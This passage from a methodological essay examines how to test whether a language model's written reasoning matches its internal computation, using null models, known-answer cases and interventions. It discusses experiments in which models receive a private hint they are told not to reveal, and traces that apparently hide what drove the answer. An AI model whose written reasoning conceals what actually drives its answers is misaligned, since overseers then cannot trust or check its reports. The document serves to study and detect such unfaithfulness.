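Gu and Milenković conclude that the assumption fails, but the numbers support a more limited conclusion. Functionally related proteins had similar surroundings twice as often as unrelated ones, so structure carries some information about function. That information is far too weak to identify individual partners, because unrelated pairs are much more common. If one pair in 100 were related, only about 2% of the pairs with similar surroundings would be related.

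The table's percentages probably cover only pairs that already had some resemblance in sequence. The study classes 53% of the unrelated pairs as having similar sequences, yet only 55,594 of the roughly 94 million possible yeast–human pairs passed a looser similarity threshold. Some of the "unrelated" proteins may also share functions that nobody has discovered yet.

The researchers then built an aligner, TARA, that learns which structural differences go with shared function. For each pair of proteins, it computes the differences between their 73 graphlet counts. A simple classifier, trained on related and unrelated pairs, uses these differences to predict whether a new pair is related, and TARA aligns the pairs predicted to be related. A chain in one species' network could then match a triangle in the other's if proteins in those positions tend to have the same functions.

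TARA predicted functions more precisely than WAVE and SANA, two aligners based on structural similarity, in six of seven tests. But the comparison favoured TARA. It selected pairs from a test set in which half were functionally related, whereas the other aligners searched all the yeast and human proteins. TARA was also trained on GO terms, which the others did not use. The results show that a classifier can learn something about function from structure, but not that TARA would beat the other methods on the same set of pairs.

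The same protein could also appear in both the training and test pairs, so a classifier might do well partly by learning which proteins have many functions. *Supervised biological network alignment with graph neural networks* avoids this by testing on proteins absent from training. A similar problem could affect a learned score for reasoning traces if different traces of the same question appeared in both sets.

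*Data-driven biological network alignment that uses topological, sequence, and functional information* (2020), the follow-up to TARA, repeats the argument that alignments often preserve many edges without matching functions. Wang, Atkinson and Hayes (2022) explain this failure differently in *SANA*, arguing that the signal in the structure is real but weak because most species' networks are sparse and incomplete. They use a partly random search to produce many good alignments, then trust the pairs that keep recurring.

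Jin and colleagues tested this idea with local alignment. DijSLA starts from a pair of proteins with similar positions in their networks and repeatedly adds a neighbouring pair, chosen at random from those with nearly the highest similarity. They ran it 100 times for each pair of species and ranked the matches by how often they recurred. For yeast and human, 67% of the top 100 predictions were correct, compared with 38% for GASOLINE, even though DijSLA's individual alignments had a much lower S3. Accuracy fell further down the ranking but was still above 19% after 10,000 predictions.

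A match that recurs across runs is informative only if the runs could have turned out differently. LePrimAlign, another aligner in the comparison, produced largely the same yeast–human alignment every time, with an average overlap of 78% between runs, compared with 2% for DijSLA. LePrimAlign's matches recurred because its search kept returning to the same region, and only 15% of its top 100 predictions were correct. The comparison put LePrimAlign and GASOLINE at some disadvantage, because they normally use sequence information, which the researchers had replaced with structural similarity. Still, DijSLA's results are good evidence that structure alone can identify proteins with similar functions.

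### Rules for comparing reasoning graphs

These tests support several rules for matching a text graph with a computation graph:

1. Test the score on altered graphs that lose edges as well as gain them. Some nodes should also split or merge, because one written step may correspond to many internal features.
2. Score the correct matching as well as the one the program finds. This shows whether a poor result comes from the score or from the search, which matters especially for Gromov–Wasserstein solvers.
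3. Check the matching against evidence that played no part in producing it, such as the effects of changing the matched features.
4. Report how many nodes have a partner, along with S3. A perfect S3 for three steps of a 50-step trace says almost nothing about the other 47.
5. Use a p-value to rule out chance, and a separate measure to show how much of the matching is right.
6. When running the search from several starting points, record which pairs recur as well as which matching scores best. If every run starts from the natural order of the sentences, their agreement may come from that starting point.
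7. Validate the score on the kind of graph it is meant for. A score that works on altered copies of a text graph may still fail when the other graph comes from a model's internal features, just as scores that worked on copies of the yeast network were poor guides to shared function between species.

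## How high a score chance and sentence order produce

A p-value depends on what counts as chance. Hayes compared protein alignments with random matchings. If two graphs have the same sentences as nodes, the matching is already known, so a researcher has to randomise the arrows instead. A null model generates graphs that have no real correspondence with the text graph. If these graphs often score as high as the computation graph, its score is not evidence that the trace matches the computation.

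### Chance in the pen problem

Suppose the computation graph of the pen problem has three arrows, chosen at random from the six that point forward. Of the 20 possible choices, one shares no arrows with the text graph, nine share one, nine share two, and one shares all three. The expected overlap is 1.5 arrows, and the probability of an overlap of two or more is 0.5. A perfect match has a probability of 0.05, so even graph A, which is identical to the text graph, only just reaches the usual cutoff for statistical significance.

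If the researcher also searches for the best matching, the probability of a perfect score rises to 0.15, because three of the 20 graphs have the text graph's shape. For a fair comparison, the researcher has to run the same search on every random graph.

Many small graphs together give stronger evidence than one. Over 100 traces like this one, random arrows would give an average overlap of 1.5, with a standard error of about 0.07. An average of 1.7 would be hard to explain by random placement, though it could still have other causes.

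### Building stronger null models

A stronger null model keeps more of the computation graph's ordinary properties, so a high score is harder to explain away.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a clearly higher real score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random forward arrows | The number of steps and arrows | Luck in where the arrows fall |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | Also the number of arrows into and out of each step | Agreement because the same steps are busy in both graphs |
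| Rewiring that keeps distances | Also how many arrows span each distance | Agreement because both graphs connect nearby steps |
| Computation graph of another trace | The model's general habits | Agreement that any trace from the model would show |
| Randomly initialised model | The text and the model's architecture | Agreement that needs no training |

Even the weakest null model should respect the order of the steps. Karrer and Newman (2009), in *Random graph models for directed acyclic networks*, argue that order is the defining property of networks such as citation records, and that the lack of cycles follows from it. If random arrows could also point backwards, the pen problem would have 12 possible arrows instead of six. The expected overlap would halve to 0.75, and a perfect match would look much less likely by chance, at 1 in 220.

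Random arrows fall evenly across the trace, but real graphs often have a plan that many steps use or an answer that draws on several results. Degree-preserving rewiring keeps these patterns because each step keeps its number of incoming and outgoing arrows. Karrer and Newman's method, adapted to arrows that run forward in a trace, cuts every arrow in half, then goes through the steps in order and joins each incoming half to a random free outgoing half from an earlier step. It sometimes draws two arrows between the same pair of steps, which matters little in a large graph. For a short trace, the researcher can discard the graphs where this happens.

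Standard rewiring ignores order. *People, Places & Things* (2026), a study of research and development networks, points out that it can produce citations to work that did not exist yet. Removing cycles afterwards may take more arrows from the random graphs than from the real one, which makes the real network look more unusual than it is. The study also notes that a null model cannot test a pattern it preserves. Graph A is an extreme case. Step 2 has one incoming arrow, which must come from step 1, so the two arrows into step 4 must come from steps 2 and 3. No other graph has the same degrees, so every rewired copy is a perfect match and the test is useless.

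*Exploring the randomness of Directed Acyclic Networks* (2010) compared four ways to randomise acyclic graphs, and its conclusions about how nodes of different degree connect depended on which properties of the graph each method preserved. A researcher should therefore choose a null model that suits the question and report it with the score.

### Keeping the distances between steps

Influence between steps falls quickly with distance. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) measured this influence by suppressing attention. It exceeded a small threshold in over 91% of neighbouring pairs, compared with 17–26% of pairs at least 11 steps apart, depending on how the model had been trained. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) likewise found that influence in written solutions to school arithmetic ran mainly from each step to the next.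 Text graphs also have many arrows between nearby steps, so they will agree with influence graphs to some extent regardless of the sentences' content.

Degree-preserving rewiring does not fully account for this. For example, it can replace the arrows 5→6 and 3→8 with 5→8 and 3→6. The average distance stays at three steps, as it always does when such a swap keeps all arrows pointing forward. But the individual distances change from 1 and 5 to 3 and 3, so the graph loses an arrow between neighbours.

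Neuroscientists have the same problem because nearby brain regions are more likely to be connected. *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) notes that a degree-preserving null model can be too lenient if it ignores a basic constraint on the network. In *Influence of Wiring Cost on the Large-Scale Architecture of Human Cortical Connectivity*, Samu, Seth and Nowotny (2014) rewired a human brain network of 998 regions and 17,865 connections. When they preserved only the degrees, the rewired networks had an average overlap with the original of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they also kept each region's total connection length from rising above its original value, the overlap was 0.49. Constraining only degrees and connection lengths therefore reproduced about half of the network's connections.

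Preserving distances alone is not enough either. In *Combined topological and spatial constraints*, distance-only models of the fly, mouse and human brains had too narrow a range of node degrees.

In a trace, an arrow's distance is the number of steps between its two ends. Swapping two arrows can't preserve both the degrees and the exact distances unless it leaves the graph unchanged. A researcher can instead sort the distances into bands, such as 1, 2–4, 5–10 and over 10, and accept only swaps that keep roughly the same number of arrows in each band. *Contributions of network structure, chemoarchitecture and diagnostic categories* used a similar null model for brain networks, which preserved degrees exactly and connection lengths approximately, and reported the results alongside those for ordinary rewiring.

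Suppose a trace has 20 steps and each graph has 30 arrows, a realistic 1.5 per step. There are 190 possible forward arrows, so two random graphs share 30 × 30 / 190, or about 4.7 arrows, on average. The expected F1 is about 0.16.

Now suppose both graphs contain all 19 arrows between neighbouring steps, and their other 11 arrows fall at random among the remaining 171 places. They then share on average 19 + 11 × 11 / 171, or about 19.7 arrows, and F1 is about 0.66. This is an extreme case, since real graphs rarely contain every neighbouring arrow, but almost all of the agreement in it comes from sentence order.

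Whether the researcher notices the effect of sentence order depends on the null model. If the null model draws forward arrows at random, the probability of sharing 19 or more is about 2 in 100 billion, which looks like overwhelming evidence. If it keeps the 19 neighbouring arrows, the graphs need to share at least three of the 11 longer ones to reach significance, which means an F1 of at least 0.73. A rule that just draws an arrow from each step to the next scores 0.78 against this text graph without using any data from the model.

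The order in which a program lists items can also inflate a score. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared a small model that predicts the next step of a formal proof with a version of it that had 75% of its weights set to zero. They listed each version's ten most important attention heads and divided the number of shared heads by the number of distinct heads in the two lists, which gave an overlap of 0.67. But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. A program that breaks ties between arrows by sentence position could inflate the score in the same way when comparing reasoning graphs.

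A high overlap can be close to chance. When Sheng and Fu extracted connections from the same model twice, the overlap was 0.78–0.80, but random selections of the same size from the sparse model overlapped by 0.75–0.77.

### Using the computation graph of another trace

Rewired graphs have no plans, calculations or checks, so a real computation graph might score higher than they do just because it resembles reasoning. To test this, a researcher can replace the computation graph with one from another trace by the same model, pairing the steps by position. The two traces should have the same number of steps.

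This is a demanding test because traces have a lot in common. Lee and colleagues compared how often different kinds of step and arrow occurred together in traces from several models. The reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 were much more alike than the two non-reasoning models from the same families were. If a text graph fits the computation behind 50 other traces as well as it fits its own, the score reflects patterns the traces share. The test is even harder when the other traces answer the same question, because their steps often follow a similar plan.

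### Does attention suppression do better than sentence order?

Lee and colleagues' attention-suppression scores predicted the text graph's arrows better than random guessing, but not significantly better than a nearest-steps rule. This held for both QwQ-32B's and Qwen2.5-32B's traces, in both mathematics and graduate-level science.

The dependencies in the text may not match those in the computation. Lee and colleagues inspected 30 pairs of steps that had extremely high suppression scores but no arrow in the text graph. Annotation errors explained only 23% of them. The other 77% were either clearly unconnected or connected only through other steps. Indirect connections are a milder disagreement because they could still produce real influence, but the published figure does not separate them from the clearly unconnected pairs.

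Alternatively, attention suppression may be too noisy to detect a match that exists. In *Thought Anchors*, it agreed only weakly with resampling. Such noise would make the suppression scores less accurate but would not affect the nearest-steps rule. Lee and colleagues also cite work by Zhong and colleagues, whose trained probes recovered the known inference arrows of synthetic logic problems from internal states. Those problems are much simpler than competition mathematics, but the result suggests that a model can represent dependencies that suppression fails to show.

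The text graph may also be unsuited to this comparison. Its arrows include reactions, corrections and restatements as well as inferences, and they start from the earliest statement of a fact, which may not be the copy that the model read. Repeating the comparison with only "infer" arrows, each starting from the latest copy of the fact, would show how much these choices affect the result.

The noise explanation has the most direct support, so the result is only weak evidence that the traces are unfaithful. But the result is a good reason to distrust any F1 score reported without a nearest-steps baseline.

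A fairer test would compare only pairs of steps that are equally far apart, so that distance alone could not produce a good result. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* defines importance by distance as the average strength of influence over all pairs a given number of steps apart. A researcher could subtract the average for that distance from each pair's influence, then check whether pairs with an arrow in the text still have more influence than pairs without one.

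### The dead salmon and the untrained model

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks often make similar errors, and that researchers should run the whole method on a system known to lack the mechanism they are looking for.

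For a trace, that system could be a copy of the model with random weights. The researcher feeds it the same text, draws its computation graph in the same way, and scores that graph against the same text graph. After repeating this with *B* random copies, the researcher estimates the p-value as

*p* = (1 + the number of random copies that score at least as high as the real model) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01. The same formula works for rewired graphs and other traces.

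The paper's experiments show how much the choice of baseline matters. The researchers trained probes on the internal states of BERT, an early language model, to detect whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than random guessing, but at no layer were the results statistically distinguishable from those for 100 randomly initialised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. In a third test, probes on another small model predicted where places are in the world. Much of this information was already in the model's initial representations of the words, and most of it remained after passing through random layers. The trained model did clearly better only in its final layers.

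The same thing could happen with reasoning graphs. If a method draws arrows between sentences with similar internal states, as CIE-Scorer does, a random model may give some of the same arrows because the sentences share words.

Beating a random model is still an easy test to pass, as the paper acknowledges. It also doesn't rule out sentence order as the source of a high score. A trained model may rely more on nearby text than a random one does, and so fit the text graph better without following the graph's particular dependencies. The paper suggests other comparisons, such as resetting only some layers or using a partly trained version of the model. For an attribution graph, the researcher would also need to train a new transcoder on each altered model, which takes a lot of compute.

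A null model also cannot distinguish between two explanations that fit equally well. The paper gives the example of a system that makes two internal copies of its input and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit with either copy alone reproduces the output perfectly, so a researcher has to change each copy separately to find out that the system uses both. In the pen problem, the £5 in the question and the £5 in step 3 could be two such copies.

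### Trying many scores, thresholds and layers

A researcher who tries three scores, five thresholds and 32 layers runs 480 tests. If there is no real correspondence, about 24 of them will have a p-value below 0.05. In brain imaging, *Evaluating Alternative Correction Methods for Multiple Comparison in Functional Neuroimaging Research* calculates that testing all of the roughly 900,000 points in a standard image would give about 45,000 false positives.

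The Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests. For 480 tests, the cutoff becomes about 0.0001, and the researcher needs at least 9,599 random graphs to get a p-value that low. The correction is stricter than necessary when the tests are related, as they are for neighbouring layers or similar thresholds. Scores based on small patterns are related too. *Network motifs come in sets* (Ginoza, 2009) found that common rewiring methods change the counts of different subgraphs together, so an excess of chains and an excess of merges may not be two independent findings.

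A better method for related tests uses the maximum score. The researcher puts all 480 scores on a common scale, such as standard deviations above each score's null average. For every random graph, the researcher calculates all 480 scores and keeps only the highest. The real graph's best score must beat most of these maxima. This accounts for the relationships between tests because each random graph goes through all of them. *Mega-analysis methods in ENIGMA*, which describes the method for brain imaging, adds that a correction should also cover the measurements and hypotheses that a study tries.

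Another option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. This suits a search for layers to study further, where a few false leads do little harm. It is less suitable for a claim that one particular trace matches the computation.

Thresholds need extra care because the choice of threshold changes the network's inferred shape, as Drakesmith, Caeyenberghs and colleagues (2015) explain in *Overcoming the effects of false positives and threshold bias*. *Examining cognition and brain networks using magnetoencephalography in paediatric autoimmune encephalitis* looked for differences between groups that persisted across thresholds. It shuffled the data 5,000 times and used the maximum results to set a critical value. It then measured how far, and over how many neighbouring thresholds, the real difference stayed above that value. Finally, it corrected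 across the different network measures. For reasoning graphs, this approach would favour a match that holds across a range of thresholds rather than one that appears at a single threshold.

A simpler alternative is to choose the score, threshold and layer on one set of traces and run a single test on another set. This works only if the researcher doesn't change the settings after seeing the test result.

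Correcting for multiple tests cannot fix a test that uses the wrong null model. In the 20-step example, the p-value against random arrows was about 2 in 100 billion. After a Bonferroni correction for 480 tests, it would still be about 1 in 100 million, even though all the agreement came from sentence order.

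## Testing a score on cases where the answer is known

Null models show what score arises when there is no correspondence. To check that the score also rises when there is some, researchers need cases where the right result is known in advance. They can get these cases in three ways.

| Source of the known answer | What the researcher knows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The task has a fixed dependency graph, such as a logic proof | Which facts support which in a correct solution | Whether the model solved the task that way |
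| The researcher builds a mechanism into a model | Which internal parts compute the answer | Whether the score also works on ordinary models |
| The researcher plants a mismatch, such as a secret hint | That the model had information its trace leaves out | Whether the model used it, unless its answer changes |

A model's internal computation is known in advance only if someone has built the mechanism into it. The pen problem's obvious solution graph, for example, stays the same even if a model calculates a price of £8 for one box and never counts the pens.

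### Probing for the graph of a proof

*LLMs Think with DAGs* relies mainly on logic puzzles with known proofs. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules, and asks whether a statement is true. In one, cold people are green, green people are young, green and young people are smart, smart people are red, and green and red people are nice. Fiona is cold, and five steps show that she is nice. In the graph of this proof, "Fiona is green" has an arrow straight to the conclusion and also a longer path through young, smart and red. The researchers define depth by the longest path, so "green" is at depth 1 and "nice" is at depth 5.

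For each statement *u*, they gave the model the facts and rules followed by that statement alone, and averaged the internal states over its tokens to get a list of numbers *z*(*u*). They then trained three probes, each with its own list of weights *w*:

depth of *u* = *w* · *z*(*u*)

distance between *u* and *v* = *w* · |*z*(*u*) − *z*(*v*)|

score for an arrow between *u* and *v* = *w* · |*z*(*u*) − *z*(*v*)|

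The last score is converted to a probability. Probes this simple can't work out a proof, so if they succeed, the model's states must already contain most of the information.

Three controls support this result. One removed the facts and rules, so that the model saw only the statement. Another replaced the internal states with simple features of the words. The third shuffled the correct depths, distances and arrows before training the probes. The real probes did much better than all three controls, and shuffling reduced performance almost to chance. The controls do not include a model with random weights that reads the full puzzle, which would show how much of the result depends on the model's training.

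The researchers reconstructed each proof graph from the probes' predictions. Reconstruction worked best in the middle layers, around layer 25 in Qwen3-14B. In one example, layer 22 recovered five of the six correct arrows. Recall was higher than precision at every layer, so the method found many of the true arrows but also added false ones.

Depth alone could account for much of a high F1. In the test proofs, 90% of pairs of statements one level apart have an arrow between them, compared with 8–11% of pairs further apart. A program given only the true depths could join every pair one level apart and get an F1 of about 0.86. This would be harder for the probes, which have to estimate depth, but a high F1 still need not mean that the states record which statements depend on each other.

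The researchers also tested whether the structure affects the model's answers. They let Qwen3-4B write 384 tokens, then slightly changed its internal states at the statements it had mentioned so that the probes' predictions fit the correct proof better. They continued each of 121 originally wrong attempts three times. Without any changes, 47 of the 363 continuations reached the right answer. With one change, 63 did, and with two further changes later in the trace, 73 did. Originally correct attempts were almost unaffected, with 332 right answers without changes and 334 with all three.

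This is some evidence that the probed directions matter. However, the answers are only true or false, so any disturbance that flips the model's answer will correct some wrong answers. The correct attempts remained stable, which counts against that explanation, but they may be harder to disturb. Steering towards a wrong proof with changes of the same size would be a better control.

Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the model reasons along the proof, because a probe may read information that the model doesn't use, as Zahedi and colleagues' "Texas" experiment showed. Steering doesn't show it either, because it changes depth, distance and adjacency together and so doesn't test any single arrow.

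The graph may also be unreliable. For school word problems, the researchers had GPT-5 mini draw it from a worked solution, but the model being tested may solve the problem in another way.

### Planting a hidden hint

Liu and colleagues planted mismatches to test a measure of how much a model relies on steps that the text does not present as support. For each token of a step, they compare the model's predictions in three situations. The model always sees the question and the part of the step already written. It also sees no earlier steps, only the supporting ones, or all of them. They measure the difference between two predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 if the predictions are identical and grows as they diverge:

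supported part = sum over tokens of KL(supporting steps ‖ no earlier steps)

unsupported part = sum over tokens of KL(all earlier steps ‖ supporting steps)

unfaithfulness = unsupported part / (supported part + unsupported part)

Under the researchers' definition, the text graph for the pen problem gives the answer one supporting step, the £24. If showing the model that step changes its prediction of the answer by 1.9, and then showing it the other steps changes the prediction by a further 0.1, the answer's unfaithfulness is 0.1 out of a total of 2, or 5%. For a whole trace, the researchers add up each of these two changes over all the steps before dividing.

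To test the measure, the researchers first recorded a model's ordinary response to a question. They then repeated the question with a private note that they told the model not to reveal. One note said that an expert considered the model's original answer correct, which should make the answer less faithful. Another gave an outline of the original solution, which should affect the whole trace. The table shows average unfaithfulness in percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model.

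| Dataset | Part measured | No note | Answer endorsed | Outline given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer | 3.1 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| | Whole trace | 17.7 | 17.2 | 18.9 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Answer | 2.9 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| | Whole trace | 19.7 | 19.6 | 20.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Answer | 5.5 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| | Whole trace | 26.0 | 24.2 | 32.8 |

On average, the scores change as predicted. Endorsing the answer raises the answer's score but not the trace's, and the outline raises the trace's score, though only slightly on the two mathematics datasets. When the model could lay out its reasoning freely instead of following a template, endorsing the answer raised the answer's unfaithfulness on MATH from 9.2% to 18.5%.

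A rise of two or three points in an average is too small to detect a hint in a single trace. The standard errors are about 0.3 points over many questions, so individual traces must differ by much more than that. The researchers also can't tell which models used the endorsement, because it repeated an answer each model had already given.

A third note avoids that problem. In it, the researchers stated that the original answer was definitely wrong, and they kept only the cases where the model then changed its answer. The model always chose its most likely token, so the note must have caused the change. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average unfaithfulness of both the answer and the trace rose on all three datasets, but four of the six rises were smaller than the standard error of the score with the note. The effect was clear for Ministral 3 8B on multi-hop questions, where the answer's unfaithfulness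 rose from 14.8% to 32.6% and the trace's from 22.1% to 32.1%.

The measure can detect a hint only indirectly. The note is part of the prompt rather than an earlier step, so the measure counts reliance on it in neither the supported nor the unsupported part. The rise probably occurs because a model that already has the answer needs the supporting steps less, which shrinks the supported part. No condition uses an irrelevant private note, which would show how much of the change comes from a longer prompt with an instruction to keep a secret.

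### Running the written graph as a program

The text graph is usually uncertain too, because someone has to draw it. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training models to write the graph themselves in a form a program can run. In the pen problem, the model would list the numbers 3, 4, 2 and 5 as nodes, then add a node that multiplies 3 by 4, one that multiplies the result by 2, and one that subtracts 5. Running the graph gives 19. The model then writes its own answer, which may differ.

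For each dataset, the researchers compare how often the executed answer is right with how often the written answer is right. The table shows the gap in percentage points, averaged over four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Prompting only | Trained on example graphs | Also trained with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGSM (generated arithmetic) | 21.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| MATH | 25.2 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
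| ProofWriter (logic) | 14.3 | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| GSM8k+ (altered school arithmetic) | 12.1 | 28.4 | 31.9 |

The gap measures whether two parts of the text are equally accurate. It is calculated without examining the model's internals or comparing the two answers question by question. If the executed answer were right only on one half of the questions and the written answer only on the other half, the gap would be zero. Training also rewarded the model for making the two answers agree, so a small gap afterward is partly what the researchers trained for. Senatorov and colleagues accept that a small gap is necessary but not sufficient for the graph to be the source of the answer.

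They therefore edited the graphs and checked whether the written answer followed. On iGSM, the answer matched the graph both before and after the edit in only 48% of cases, despite the gap of 0.2 points. Some failures may be mistakes in calculating the new result, but the gap clearly makes the models seem to follow their graphs more closely than they do.

The researchers could confirm a mismatch using GSM8k+, which keeps the original problems but changes what the arithmetic symbols mean. The prompt gave the new definitions, such as "+" meaning "add the two numbers and subtract 2". Qwen3-4B's graphs produced the right answer 44% of the time when executed with these definitions, but its written answers were right only 0.2% of the time. The written answers matched the answers to the original problems 42% of the time.

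The researchers conclude that the model had memorised the original answers, and a separate test suggests that it had seen some of them in training. But the model could also have followed its graph using ordinary arithmetic. A correct graph would then give the original answer, which would explain why 42% is so close to 44%. The editing test, in which no answer on GSM8k+ passed, does not rule this out, because it also used the new definitions. Scoring the edited graphs with ordinary arithmetic would distinguish the two explanations. If the answers changed with the edits, the model was using its graph, and a structural score that rated these traces as unfaithful would be wrong about their dependencies.

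### Models with a built-in circuit

Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows exactly which parts compute what. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues point out in *InterpBench* (2024) that most weights and activations in such a model are zero, and that its features never overlap as they do in trained models. A method could work well on these models and fail on trained ones.

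InterpBench contains 86 small transformers that are more realistic but still have known circuits. Of these, 85 implement Tracr programs, and one implements a simplified circuit for the name-completion task that Mahale also studied. Gupta and colleagues assign each node of the known circuit to attention heads or MLPs in a new model, and train that model in three ways at once:

1. It has to give the right output on ordinary inputs.
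2. The researchers run the circuit and the model on two inputs, and copy the value of one circuit node from the second run into the first. The model's output has to change in the same way as the circuit's.
3. They do the same with a part of the model that is outside the circuit. The output has to stay correct.

The third requirement is new. Without it, parts outside the circuit often influenced the output, even though the model gave correct answers and the assigned parts behaved as intended. The 16 models that the researchers evaluated in most detail met all three requirements on their test inputs. When the researchers instead set parts to zero, some parts outside the circuit affected the output. The researchers suggest that the circuits may not be entirely accurate, but note that many in the field consider this test unreliable.

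They then used the models to test methods for finding circuits. A method scores well if it tends to rank connections in the true circuit above the others. ACDC, which finds connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison, based partly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two. However, the strict training also left the models with very small gradients, which may have put subnetwork probing at a disadvantage because it relies on gradients. The benchmark's models are therefore still somewhat unrealistic.

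These models don't write any reasoning, so they can test whether a computation graph is right but not whether it matches a trace. Testing a structural score would require pairs of models that write the same text but compute the answer differently. Both might write the four sentences of the pen problem, with one calculating £19 from the £24 in step 2 and the other calculating it directly from the question and ignoring the steps. A good score should be higher for the first model, and it couldn't distinguish the two by their wording because the text is identical.

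A researcher could adapt the training method to build such a pair. Replacing the internal state at "£24" with one from a different problem should change the first model's answer but not the second's. The researcher would have to assign circuit nodes to particular tokens as well as to heads and MLPs, because one head can serve several steps. The graphs would also need a node for the question, because the second model gets its answer from the question.

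The score is worth calculating twice, once from the built-in circuit and once from a graph the researcher traces without knowing the circuit. The tracing method is at fault if the score separates the models only with the built-in circuit, and the score itself is at fault if it separates them with neither the circuit nor the graph. Success would still only show that the score works on small models, since each InterpBench model performs a single task.

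### Human labels in FaithCoT-Bench

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected over 1,000 traces from four language models for *FaithCoT-Bench* and had two experts label each one as faithful or unfaithful. The experts first worked independently, then discussed every case where they disagreed or felt unsure, and finally checked each other's labels against a list of eight signs of unfaithfulness. They discarded cases they couldn't agree on. Their final agreement was 0.81 to 0.97 by Cohen's kappa, which uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. These figures overstate how often two people would agree independently, because they were calculated after the experts had discussed their labels and removed disputed cases.

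The more serious problem is that the experts saw only the text. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step. Suppose a model writes "Three boxes cost £24, so the customer pays £19" without counting the pens. An expert might mark this as a skipped step, but if the model priced each box at £8, it never counted the pens either, so the text left nothing out. The full four-sentence trace shows no sign of unfaithfulness, even if the model had worked out £19 before it started writing, which the experts could only guess from the wording.

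The labels also vary with correctness. The experts labelled 52% of traces with wrong answers as unfaithful (204 of 393), but only 23% of traces with correct answers (185 of 790). Models may be less faithful when they get a question wrong. But errors may also have made the traces look unfaithful to the experts, especially since Liu and colleagues' measure showed no consistent link with correctness.

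Shen, Wang and colleagues describe the internal reasoning as unobservable and the visible signs as "practical substitutes", and they leave checking the signs against the model's internals to future work. The labels are useful for training a program to imitate expert readers, but they are not ground truth about the model's computation. A score that measured that computation perfectly could therefore do badly on this benchmark.

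The results fit that concern. Language models that read and judged the trace generally did best, while methods based on the model's token probabilities did worst. On Llama 3.1 8B's logic traces, the best judge had an F1 of 77.7%. That is well above both CIE-Scorer and the best rival that Shen and colleagues later listed for that dataset, so their comparison evidently left this result out.

### Damaging a known match by degrees

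A researcher can test a score without knowing anything about a model's internals by starting with two identical graphs and replacing arrows in one of them. The biologists made their noisy copies of the yeast network in a similar way, but they only added arrows. If the score measures correspondence, it should always get worse as more arrows are replaced.

Suppose a text graph has 25 steps and 40 arrows. The researcher makes an exact copy to stand in for the computation graph, then removes 5%, 10% or 25% of its arrows and adds the same number in new places. New arrows must point forward and should span roughly the same distances as the old ones, so that the score can't detect the damage from distance alone. With each step matched to itself, the scores would be:

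| Score | No damage | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| S3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein cost | 0 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.032 |
| Density | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

Density fails completely because the number of arrows never changes. The other three scores respond as they should, but their formulas guarantee this. The test is more informative for scores that a program has learned from examples and for scores that search for a matching, since the search may find a wrong matching that hides some of the damage. For a search, the researcher should also record how many steps the search matches to themselves.

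The graphs have to be large enough to allow small doses of damage. The pen problem has only three arrows, so replacing one damages a third of the graph. Each dose also needs many random versions, because losing the arrow into the answer may matter far more than losing one between two side remarks. It also helps to test removing and adding arrows separately, because some scores, such as edge correctness, respond to only one of them.

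Besides checking that the average score falls steadily as damage increases, the researcher should check how often the score ranks a less damaged graph above a more damaged one. Guessing would be right half the time. The comparisons must include graphs from different traces. Suppose damaging one trace's graph lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.7, and damaging another's lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4. The score ranks both pairs correctly, but the second trace's perfect match scores below the first trace's damaged graph, so no single threshold could separate good matches from bad ones.

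The next version of the test should include realistic errors in drawing the graphs. With a text graph from Lee and colleagues' best automatic annotator, F1 would be only 0.65 for a perfect match and would fall to about 0.62, 0.59 and 0.49 at the three doses. A 5% mismatch would be almost impossible to detect in one trace, though averaging over many traces might reveal it.

Passing these tests is a minimum requirement, because success on damaged copies may not carry over to real pairs of graphs, as the yeast experiments showed. A harder test would vary the degree of mismatch by changing the model's computation instead of the graph. For example, Liu and colleagues' private outline could include a quarter, half or all of the solution's subgoals. A score that detects hidden dependence should get steadily worse as the outline includes more of them.

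## Checking a claimed match by intervening on the model

A score that passes tests on damaged copies can still be wrong about a particular trace. Biologists checked their alignments against the functions of the matched proteins. No database lists the functions of reasoning steps, but a researcher can change a step and see what else changes.

In language models, as in proteins, similarity in structure and similarity in function don't always match. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle compared the circuits that five models used for ten tasks. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as grammar, and five tested its use, such as reasoning. Circuits for different form tasks shared few edges. But when the researchers left only one circuit working normally, circuits for form tasks did better on other form tasks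 than on use tasks, a similarity that counting shared edges had missed.

### Keeping the test separate from the graph

An intervention can't confirm an arrow that a researcher drew from its result, just as a functional annotation inferred from sequence can't confirm a match based on sequence. Levy and colleagues found influences by removing steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* draws arrows by changing the internal state at one step and measuring how the model's predictions at a later step shift. Repeating either intervention would show only that the measurement is stable.

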